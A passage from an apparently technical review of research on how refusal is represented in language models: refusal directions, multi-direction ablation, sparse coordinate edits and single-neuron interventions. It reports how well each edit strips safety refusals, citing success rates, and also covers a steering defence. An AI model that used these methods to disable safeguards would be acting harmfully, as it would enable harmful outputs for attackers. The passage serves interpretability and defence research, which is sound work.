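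Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, removed each in turn, and tracked how strongly the other appeared at later layers. Removing either direction weakened the other. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer l under consideration,

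cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l after removing μ, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ swapped. Here x_l is the activation vector at layer l, and the cosine measures how closely it points along the given direction. Because the comparison covers every layer, it includes the indirect effects that orthogonality misses. In practice the researchers penalised differences between the two cosines, so the directions they found satisfy the definition approximately.

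They found several refusal directions that were nearly independent in this sense, both of the difference in means and of each other. Each new direction tended to suppress refusal less than the previous one, though still far more than a random vector. The researchers also optimised strings of text to suppress one of these directions, and the strings got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. This makes it less likely that the direction lies in a part of activation space that real text never reaches.

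### Removing several directions at once

If several directions each contribute to refusal, removing them together should suppress refusal more than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by removing their independent directions from Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each direction removed, up to four. At that point it exceeded the rate from removing the difference in means, and removing more directions added little. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such improvement, which suggests that they were versions of the same direction.

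Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) obtained larger gains in a different way in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. They argue that harmful requests occupy a curved region of activation space, which a single average describes poorly. They use a self-organising map, an algorithm that keeps neighbouring points on a grid close together in the data, to place a grid of points across this region. They then subtract the mean activation for harmless requests from each point to get a set of candidate directions. With a single point, the method reduces to the ordinary difference in means. An automated search picks the combination of two to seven directions that works best on a validation set.

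Removing the chosen combination beat removing a single direction in all eight models tested. The table gives HarmBench success rates for six of them.

| Model | One direction (difference in means) | Two directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 89% | 96% |
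| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 89% | 94% |

The gains are largest where the single direction did badly, and some of those baselines look low. For Llama-2 7B, Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Piras and colleagues kept the prompt and could not reproduce the 22.6%. The comparison also changes both the number of directions removed and how they were chosen. The combinations came from a search that scored each one by its success at eliciting harmful answers, whereas the single direction was a plain average. A search for the best single direction would show how much of the gain came from choosing well and how much from removing more directions.

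The selected directions were moderately to strongly aligned with each other, and Piras and colleagues conclude that requiring orthogonality, as the cones do, may exclude useful directions. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because closely aligned directions can still span several dimensions. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 but together span the whole plane, so removing everything in their span also removes (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the first. In Llama-2 7B, removing seven of the selected directions reduced the average distance of harmful requests from their centre from 5.85 to 1.25, and the distance between the harmful and harmless centres from 8.82 to 2.18. The edit therefore erased much of what distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and from each other.

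### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, either because they lack a needed capability, such as access to live data, or because the question is incomplete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for refusals over missing capabilities or unclear questions.

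When the researchers added these directions, however, the effects were very similar. They used 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each kind. Strong steering along almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly every prompt. Gemma, for example, refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen 7B's refusal rates at around 50%.

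Such high refusal rates may make the directions look more alike than they are, since their refusal rates can't differ much once the model refuses everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and saw the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign prompts, though the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The directions differed most visibly in how the refusals were worded. One produced reminders that the model is not human, another short expressions of confusion, and others moral or legal objections.

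Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. Joad and colleagues measured how many previously refused harmful prompts the model answered after each edit.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category (range over 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87% | 70% | 81% |

The mixed direction is still a single vector, so one direction was again enough to suppress most refusals, provided the researchers estimated it from varied examples. A simple model shows why variety might help. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part specific to that category. If all these parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other, any two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5, close to the measured values. Removing one category's direction then removes only half of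 an activation's component along c. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the specific parts relative to c, so removing the average removes 11/12 of that component.

The simple model does not explain why single directions worked so much better in Qwen than in Gemma. The paper's results are also not fully consistent. The paper states that removing a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but on the pooled prompts the general safety direction overturned only 2–14% of refusals.

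Joad and colleagues also found evidence of a component shared across categories of refusal. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active across many categories, but more were active in only one or a few. Steering with ten refusal-related features per category reproduced the general rise in refusals, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

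*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as t-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as an experimenter uses more directions, up to t, and then stops improving. Control means both inducing the behaviour by adding the directions and suppressing it by removing them, while keeping the output coherent. In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, safety refusals were one-dimensionally steerable. One direction controlled them nearly as well as five, and different extraction methods found different directions that worked about equally well.

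One of the methods, principal component analysis, gave poor control in Llama. This may be because it subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless requests before looking for patterns, and that average is what a difference in means keeps.

Refusals caused by an instruction were far harder to remove. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, then tried to stop the refusals by removing up to five directions extracted from ordinary refusals and acceptances. This had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's output incoherent. Removing the safety direction also did little to stop the refusals. The tests used only 50 prompts per setting, but the contrast was large. A model can evidently produce the same apology through more than one mechanism, and the single-direction result applies to the one that safety training created.

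The direction can also depend on the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed substantially. The Bashkir direction was almost orthogonal to the English one (cosine about −0.01) and had almost no effect on refusals in English. But the Bashkir signal peaked at much later layers than the English one, so comparing them at the same layer may exaggerate the difference.

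### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In these experiments, the model usually both represents the harmful requests as harmful and refuses them, so a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

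The researchers examined activations at two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template that follows it. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that it accepted clustered with harmless ones. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

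Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from the usual "No" to "Certainly", as though the model classed them as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

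The second half of this result could also arise if the refusal direction simply promotes negative words, because it would then favour "No" regardless of the model's assessment of the request. A reader of the researchers' online summary raised a related point, and they agreed that the direction may produce refusal words without representing the act of declining. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm intact.

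A classifier that uses the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly judged 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. The signal also persisted after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests, so suppressing refusal does not necessarily erase the information that a request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) builds on this by proposing a fine-tuning defence that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

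### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the decision to refuse may form after the prompt ends. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) studied four such models. Three had learned to reason through distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had received reinforcement learning and explicit safety training.

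For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains, so what the model writes while reasoning affects whether it refuses. In one distilled model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. The model usually complied when it opened by treating the task as its own problem, and usually refused when it opened by describing the task as another person's request. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

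Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted refusal directions by comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. All the prompts were harmful or borderline, so this comparison reflects refusal more directly than the usual one between harmful and harmless prompts. They took one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. On 487 new prompts, removing either direction greatly reduced the share that the models refused.

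| Model | No edit | Chain-of-thought direction removed | End-of-prompt direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39% | 0.4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 4% | 7% |

These figures count a prompt as refused if its answers averaged below 0.4 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The edits were less reliable on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Average scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B between 0.50 and 0.60. Scores were lower partly because some output was broken. Removing the end-of-prompt direction raised the share of chains of thought that GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish from 2% to 40%.

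Removing the chain-of-thought direction also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms, much more than the small changes Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

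That may be right, but the benchmarks also differ. Their tests require long chains of reasoning, in which small disturbances at each token can accumulate, whereas MMLU needs only a short answer. Running both kinds of test on both kinds of model would show how much of the difference comes from reasoning. The two refusal directions also had low cosine similarity, so these models appear to have more than one refusal direction, but removing one of them eliminated most refusals.

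### Do many directions make refusal robust?

One might hope that a refusal mechanism with several dimensions would have backups. Whether it does depends on how the model combines the signals, which a count of dimensions doesn't reveal. Suppose a model has two independent harm signals, a and b, and both equal 0.8 for a harmful request. Compare two rules for refusing:

- Refuse if a + b > 1. The sum is 1.6, so the model refuses. Removing either signal leaves 0.8, and the model complies.
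- Refuse if the larger of a and b exceeds 0.5. Removing either signal leaves the other at 0.8, and the model still refuses.

Both rules use two dimensions, but only the second has a backup. The first gives an attacker two ways to succeed, and each signal added to its sum may create another.

Most of the evidence on safety refusals seems closer to the first rule. A set of directions qualifies as a concept cone if removing any one of them suppresses refusal, so a five-dimensional cone gives an attacker many directions to choose from instead of one. Wollschläger and colleagues found that trying a few directions from a cone and keeping the best result for each prompt worked better than making the same number of attempts with a single direction. Wang and colleagues also found several directions that each worked alone.

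Some results suggest that refusal has partial backups, meaning other directions that help sustain it after the first is removed. Piras and colleagues found that removing a second direction from Llama-3 8B raised attack success from 15% to 82%. The same pattern would appear if the first direction was a poor estimate and the second corrected it. Joad and colleagues' results for this model favour the poor-estimate explanation, since a single direction estimated from mixed examples overturned 70% of refusals, while directions estimated from a single category overturned at most 39%.

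Backups on this scale would hardly slow an attacker, who can remove seven directions with the same formula used to remove one. Seven is also a tiny fraction of the 4,096 dimensions in a typical activation vector. A defence would have to make refusal survive the removal of many more directions, or make their removal ruin the model's usefulness. The reasoning models come closest to the second, but a model can still do a great deal after a 5–30% loss.

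### Few directions need not mean few coordinates

Removing one direction can change every coordinate, and so can removing several. Take an activation vector with four coordinates, h = (5, 1, 3, 1), and two orthogonal directions:

r₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

r₂ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

The components of h along them are 5 and 3. Removing both gives

h − 5r₁ − 3r₂ = (1, 0, −1, 0)

This edit has rank two and changes all four coordinates.

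But a cone can contain a direction that uses fewer coordinates than its basis vectors. Here r₁ + r₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0), which lies inside the cone and has only two nonzero entries. If r₁ and r₂ formed a refusal cone, an attacker could suppress refusal along r₁ + r₂ by changing only two coordinates.

The example works because r₁ and r₂ line up neatly. In general, combining k directions is only guaranteed to give a vector with k − 1 zero entries, so five directions in a space of 4,096 coordinates might still leave 4,092 entries to change, even if the weights could be negative. Experiments have to test separately whether refusal depends on only a few coordinates, by restricting which coordinates they change.

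## How many coordinates of the residual stream carry refusal?

Published estimates range from about half of the residual stream's coordinates down to nine out of 3,072. Much of the gap arises because some researchers counted the coordinates that hold part of the refusal direction, some counted those an edit has to change, and others counted those that help strengthen refusal rather than weaken it. All of these counts depend on which axes the model uses.

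### What makes a basis privileged

The residual stream's axes are arbitrary in principle, and *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, makes use of this. Rotating the residual stream leaves a model's output unchanged if the weights rotate with it. Take a block that computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a nonlinear function, and a rotation matrix Q. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. Given the rotated input Qx, the new block returns

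Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = Q F(x)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The block makes the same update as before, expressed along new axes. The usual normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation preserves. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next block's weights can absorb these scales. The original and rotated models would give identical answers, yet an edit to one coordinate of the first would typically correspond to an edit to nearly every coordinate of the second.

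Trained models have a privileged basis in the residual stream, meaning a set of axes that they treat differently from other directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the basis to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its behaviour depends on the axes.

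Later experiments support this explanation. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) trained a small matrix model from the same starting point with and without a rotation. The rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while ordinary gradient descent reached the same solution to within rounding error. In language models, the LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the privileged basis disappeared when stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running averages along rotated axes, which almost eliminated unusually large activations. The coordinates of a model trained with Adam are therefore probably meaningful, but refusal need not align with them.

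### Which components write the refusal direction?

Siu and colleagues studied four open-weight models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They first found the layer at which ablating the difference-in-means direction worked best. The components upstream of that layer are the token embedding and the attention and MLP blocks of every earlier layer. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 layers come before it, so there are 27 components.

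The researchers then ablated the direction from the outputs of chosen components, before those outputs joined the stream. With 27 components there are 134 million possible subsets, so they searched for a small one in two stages:

1. They repeatedly dropped the component that contributed least to reducing the stream's projection onto the refusal direction. They stopped when another removal would leave less than 95% of the full reduction.
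2. They dropped further components according to the attack success rate on 463 validation prompts, and stopped when another removal would cost more than five percentage points.

The table gives success rates on 512 test prompts, each as a share of the rate from ablating the direction once in the residual stream itself. The last two columns add a restriction on coordinates, explained below.

| Model | Components kept | Effect kept | Coordinates kept | Effect kept with both restrictions |
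|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 88% | 51% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28% | 91% | 53% | 88% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 38% | 97% | 54% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 101% | 54% | 99% |

As a control, Siu and colleagues ablated the direction from only the components they had excluded. The success rate was 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, so in these models it matters which components are edited. The rate was higher in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%), where the excluded components make up over 70% of the total and evidently carry some of the refusal signal.

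The selected set is one of several that would work. Before the second stage, removing any single component made almost no difference, because the others could make up for it. When the researchers broke ties at random, the resulting sets for each model shared a core of 8 to 12 components. The paper also states that success rates stayed within about five points under every stopping threshold tested, but its own figures show a drop of 13 to 20 points in three of the four models at the loosest first-stage threshold.

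Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. Many of their outputs pointed along it for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones, whereas MLP blocks tended to push towards refusal for both. The selected components together accounted for only 50–63% of the direction, and many small contributions from other components made up the rest.

### Why half the coordinates is not very sparse

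Siu and colleagues used a mask that keeps the smallest set of coordinates holding a chosen share of the refusal direction's squared length. For the toy direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the squared entries are 0.36, 0.64 and 0, so the second coordinate alone holds 64%. In the real models, 51–54% of the coordinates held 95% of the squared length. When the researchers applied masks directly to the residual stream, about a tenth of the coordinates were enough to preserve up to half of the effect.

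A random direction would give numbers similar to these. If a direction's entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the largest 55% hold 95% of its squared length, and the largest 12% hold half. The paper describes the refusal directions as roughly Gaussian, apart from one to eight unusually large entries in each model. Needing half the coordinates is therefore about what one would expect if refusal had no particular relationship to the axes.

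It is also unclear whether the edit changed only those coordinates, because the paper gives two incompatible formulas. With r scaled to length 1, the main text's version is

h′ = h − ((m⊙h)·r) r

and an appendix gives

h′ = h − (r·h)(m⊙r)

Here m is 1 for coordinates in the mask and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first formula computes the projection from only the masked coordinates, then subtracts a multiple of the whole direction. The second computes the projection from every coordinate but changes only the masked ones. The two give different results for h = (3, 1, 2) with a mask that keeps only the second coordinate.

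| Formula | Amount subtracted | Result | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (2.52, 0.36, 2) | 2 |
| Appendix | 2.6 × (0, 0.8, 0) | (3, −1.08, 2) | 1 |

If the experiments used the first formula, the result shows where the refusal signal lies, but the edit still changed almost every coordinate. If they used the second, the edit changed only about half the coordinates of each edited vector, which is its L0 count. The appendix describes its version as the one used throughout the paper, and the tests of general ability certainly used it. Even with the second formula, the attack budget is large. Changing 51% of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates at 13 components means changing about 15,000 numbers per token.

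The second formula also makes the strong results at 95% unsurprising. If the mask holds a share t of the squared length, then

r·h′ = (1 − t)(r·h)

In the toy example t = 0.64, so the component along r falls from 2.6 to 0.936. A 95% mask removes 95% of the component for every prompt, so it should work almost as well as removing all of it. Editing only the coordinates outside the mask removes the other 5%. Siu and colleagues also tried this, and it kept at most 14% of the effect, even though these coordinates made up 46–49% of the total. The coordinates outside the mask hold very little of the direction, which can explain the small effect. Siu and colleagues instead interpret it as evidence that the large coordinates have a special function.

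### The random-rotation control

To test whether the result depended on the model's own axes, Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates and steered with those. Across five rotations per model, this produced an average of 0.6–11.2% of the full effect, compared with 97–102% for the original direction under the same mask. The control rules out the possibility that such an edit suppresses refusal whatever direction it uses, for instance by damaging the model generally.

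The rotation experiment does not test whether the choice of axes matters, because the researchers rotated the direction but not the activations. A randomly rotated direction is nearly orthogonal to the original, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in Gemma. Ablating it should do almost nothing to refusal even without a mask, so the failure doesn't show that masking the wrong coordinates caused it.

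A fairer test would rotate the weights and activations, as SliceGPT does, along with the refusal direction. The model would behave exactly as before, but the refusal direction would look like a random vector along the new axes, with 95% of its squared length in about 55% of the coordinates. By the arithmetic above, the masked edit would again remove 95% of the refusal component. If the edit worked equally well, the model's original axes would have reduced the share of coordinates needed only from about 55% to between 51% and 54%. Such a slight advantage would fit the small gap that De Varda and colleagues found when they matched coordinates across models.

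### Effects on other abilities

Siu and colleagues found that the restricted edit can do much less damage than ablating the whole direction from every upstream component. In Phi-4-Mini, this full edit reduced MMLU accuracy by 22.4 percentage points and GSM8K accuracy by 28.1, while the restricted edit reduced them by 2.0 and 1.4. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.59 with the full edit and 0.11 with the restricted one. In the other three models, neither edit changed either accuracy score by more than three points.

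Phi's 96% success rate under the full edit therefore came with a large loss of general ability. The restricted edit changed fewer components and fewer coordinates, so we can't tell from this comparison which reduction preserved Phi's ability. Editing only the selected components, without a mask, would separate the two effects.

### Counting the coordinates an edit changes

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give a clearer L0 count in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They set most entries of a steering vector to zero, so the edit directly changes only the remaining coordinates. They applied the vector at one layer and at every token, subtracting it to suppress refusal and adding it to induce it.

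To choose coordinates, they compared the next token the model would write with and without steering. They estimated how strongly each coordinate pushed the model towards the steered token per unit of change, and kept those with the strongest push. This resembles changing the inputs with the largest weights first in a linear model, though in a network the estimates are approximate.

The table shows results for difference-in-means vectors. The harmful requests come from the StrongREJECT test set, which was not used to choose the coordinates. Without steering, the models answered 1–4% of the harmful requests and refused almost none of the harmless ones.

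| Model | Coordinates changed | Harmful requests answered after subtracting | Harmless requests refused after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 2,304 | 85% | 100% |
| | About 120 | 65% | 94% |
| | About 18 | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All 3,072 | 87% | 97% |
| | About 120 | 83% | 97% |
| | 9 | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | All 4,096 | 89% | 99% |
| | About 120 | 78% | 81% |
| | About 4 | 43% | 4% |

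Changing nine coordinates was enough to suppress most refusals in Llama. The same nine worked across the whole test set, which suggests that many prompts share a weak point. This edit changes nine numbers per token, compared with about 15,000 for the restricted edit in Gemma, though the models and methods differ.

The choice of coordinates mattered a lot in Llama. Keeping the nine largest entries of the vector instead let through only 11% of harmful requests, and keeping nine random ones let through 13%. An entry is large when harmful and harmless prompts differ greatly at that coordinate, but later layers may not respond much to the difference. Siu and colleagues ranked coordinates by size, so their method could have missed a much smaller set that also works. In Qwen, however, the four largest entries worked about as well as the four with the strongest estimated push.

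Random subsets also worked when they were large enough. When a random sixth of the coordinates were changed, Llama complied with 67% of harmful requests and Gemma with only 8%. Llama therefore seems to have a few very influential coordinates and a refusal signal spread redundantly over many others. An attacker can target either, so the redundancy does not protect the model.

Cheng and colleagues also trained steering vectors with two methods. These vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another and with the difference in means, but their most influential coordinates overlapped more than expected by chance. This overlap is better evidence than the random-rotation control that particular coordinates matter for refusal, though it does not show how few coordinates would be enough with a different set of axes.

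Steering made Llama worse at predicting general text. Its perplexity rose from 12.0 without steering to 15.8 with the full vector and 20.9 with nine coordinates. The judge checked responses to harmful requests for unsafe content but did not score their usefulness, so some of the 83% may be poor answers.

### Strengthening refusal with 5% of coordinates

Defenders can use the same kind of edit in the opposite direction. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (*Jailbreak Antidote*, 2025) tried to make models refuse harmful requests disguised with jailbreak prompts. They recorded activations at the last token of benign and harmful prompts and found the direction along which the activations varied most. They kept only the 5% of the direction's coordinates with the largest entries, then added this sparse vector to the activations at the last token of each new prompt. The paper calls the coordinates "neurons",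 but they belong to the residual stream.

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, using 100 harmful requests and ten jailbreak methods. The share of attacks blocked rose from 69% to 99% in Llama-3 8B and from 63% to 94% in Qwen2 72B, but only from 63% to 78% in Llama-3.1 8B. The paper reports the same blocking rates for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen1.5 7B under every defence, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

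A judge compared the defended models' answers to ordinary requests with those of the undefended model. The defended models scored 47–54%, where 50% means no change in quality. Changing 5% of the coordinates blocked about as many attacks as changing all of them, but changing all of them sharply reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Changing 0.5% gave no meaningful protection. Changing the largest coordinates usually worked better than changing random ones.

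The 5% figure also depends on the strength of the edit, because a stronger edit can partly make up for changing fewer coordinates. Shen and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each model, within the range that kept its output coherent.

### Does a count for strengthening apply to weakening?

Changing the same coordinates can make a model more safe or less safe. When Shen and colleagues reversed the sign of their edit, the models became less safe than with no edit. But the number of coordinates needed may differ between the two directions, because prompts start at different distances from the point where a model switches between refusing and answering.

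Suppose a model refuses when a score is above zero. A disguised harmful request scores −1, so the model answers it, while the same request asked plainly scores +4. If changing 5% of the coordinates can move the score by at most 2, it can make the model refuse the disguised request but can't make it answer the plain one. In Shen and colleagues' plots, jailbreak prompts lay between the benign and harmful groups in deeper layers, which fits the idea that disguised requests fall just short of refusal. Their defence may therefore have needed only a small change to the activations to make the model refuse.

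Whether a few coordinates are better at suppressing refusal or inducing it can vary between models. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, nine coordinates suppressed most of Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but adding the same nine entries made it refuse only 5% of harmless ones. In Gemma, limiting the edit to about 120 coordinates weakened the edit's power to suppress refusal more than its power to induce it. The number of coordinates that a defence such as Jailbreak Antidote needs may therefore be higher or lower than the number an attack needs, even on the same model.

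## Can a few neurons, or one, decide whether a model refuses?

In seven chat models, forcing a single neuron to an extreme value suppresses most refusals. Earlier studies estimated that about 3% or 5% of a model matters for safety. In another recent study, a model with 50 neurons switched off mostly reworded its refusals. These results are hard to compare because researchers define "neuron" differently, change neurons in different ways and score the replies by different rules.

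### What the percentages count

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated that about 3% of the neurons in Llama-2's chat models are critical for safety. They used "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix, so 3% of the 7B model is about 200 million weights. An MLP neuron in that model uses about 12,000 weights, so changing 3% of the weights could alter nearly every neuron.

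They scored each weight by how much zeroing it would affect refusals of harmful requests, and separately by how much it would affect ordinary answers. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing just under 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Removing less than 1% was enough if the attacker also added an optimised string to the request or changed how the software samples each word.

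When the researchers zeroed the weights that mattered most for refusals, accuracy fell to about 35%, so many of those weights must also support general language ability. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase from a list, so some successes may have been useless text.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, measured how many MLP neurons it takes to add safety to a model. They gave three models with about 7 billion parameters ordinary instruction tuning, then trained a copy of each for safety. While the less safe model wrote an answer, they overwrote chosen neurons at every token with the values the safer copy computed for the same text. Overwriting about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, raised the less safe model to over 90% of the safer copy's performance on a safety score. Overwriting the same number of random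 neurons had no effect.

That score has no natural zero, so a clearer measure is how much of the gap between the two copies closed. The paper's figures put this at 81–102% on the main test set and 71–82% on HarmBench. The experiment was also likely to locate the safety behaviour in neurons, because the safety training could only rescale MLP activations. Restoring a behaviour may require many parts working together, while disabling a few of them would be enough to break it. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons an attacker has to disable.

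In *NeuroStrike*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in each MLP block to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then zeroed the units that counted most strongly towards "harmful". They zeroed less than 0.6% of the units in the layers they edited, but they edited blocks throughout the model, so the total was still in the hundreds or thousands, according to Kazemi and colleagues. *NeuroStrike* also treated the two sums that feed each gated neuron as separate units.

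Across 11 models, the success rate rose from 12.1% to 76.9%. After the edit, it ranged from 41% in a small Gemma model to 89% in Phi-4. Two of the models answered many of the requests without any edit. For the other nine, the average rose from 2% to 75%. Zeroing only half of the selected units, starting with the earliest layers, gave 45.8% across all 11. Changes in average scores on six language tests ranged from +0.3 to −6.4 percentage points. The paper is inconsistent about the average share of units removed, giving 0.4% in the main results and 1.4% in a later comparison of selection thresholds.

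### Forcing one neuron to an extreme value

Kazemi and colleagues changed only one neuron in each model. They tested five Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion. They looked for neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts and strongly affect the probability of a refusal. On a validation set, they tried the five best candidates at a range of fixed values, then tested the best combination of neuron and value on JailbreakBench.

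The success rate averaged 91.7% and ranged from 77% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 98% in two other models. A variant was also tested that adapts the forced value to each prompt, based on how strongly the neuron normally responds to it. The table compares both versions with ablating the refusal direction at every layer.

| Intervention | Success rate | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in GSM8K (points) |
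|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, same value for every prompt | 91.7% | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron, value adapted to the prompt | 90.4% | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Refusal direction removed at every layer | 93.1% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The largest MMLU loss from the fixed value was 18.2 points, in Llama-3.1 70B. The adapted variant causes almost no loss by comparison, but these tests don't measure how much it damages the model during an attack. MMLU questions barely activate the neuron, so the variant hardly changes it. On a harmful prompt, the variant can push the neuron as far as the fixed version does. The 8.8-point loss may therefore be a better guide to the quality of the harmful answers.

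In every model, the most effective value had the opposite sign to the neuron's usual response to harmful prompts and was at least about three times as large in magnitude. In one model it was more than thirty times as large. Switching the neuron off by setting it to zero was within the range tested, but was never the most effective option.

Fixing a neuron's activation steers the residual stream along the neuron's output vector, so that vector's direction matters. In two of the seven models, the neuron the researchers chose had the output vector best aligned with the refusal direction of any neuron in its layer. Even in those two, the cosine similarity was below 0.2, though well above chance. Any large push might disrupt refusal to some degree, so a useful control would be to force randomly chosen neurons to equally extreme values.

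The same attack worked much less well on a single coordinate of the residual stream. The best coordinate gave a success rate of 45% in Llama-3.1 8B, which is still high for changing one coordinate, and 39% in Qwen3-8B. The best neuron in each model gave over 90%. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each unit's activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap. The activations hardly overlapped for the neurons, but for the best coordinates they overlapped partly in Llama and almost completely in Qwen. This fits the idea that neurons have more distinct roles than coordinates do.

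In Qwen3-14B, changing either of two other neurons alone was also enough to bypass refusal. Refusal in that model therefore doesn't depend on one unique neuron, and an attacker has at least three to choose from.

### Fifty neurons that control the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, reached a very different conclusion about Qwen3-4B. They looked for neurons that respond when someone scrambles the letters in a request's key words, and whose output directly favours the usual opening words of a refusal over those of an acceptance. They zeroed the top 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons.

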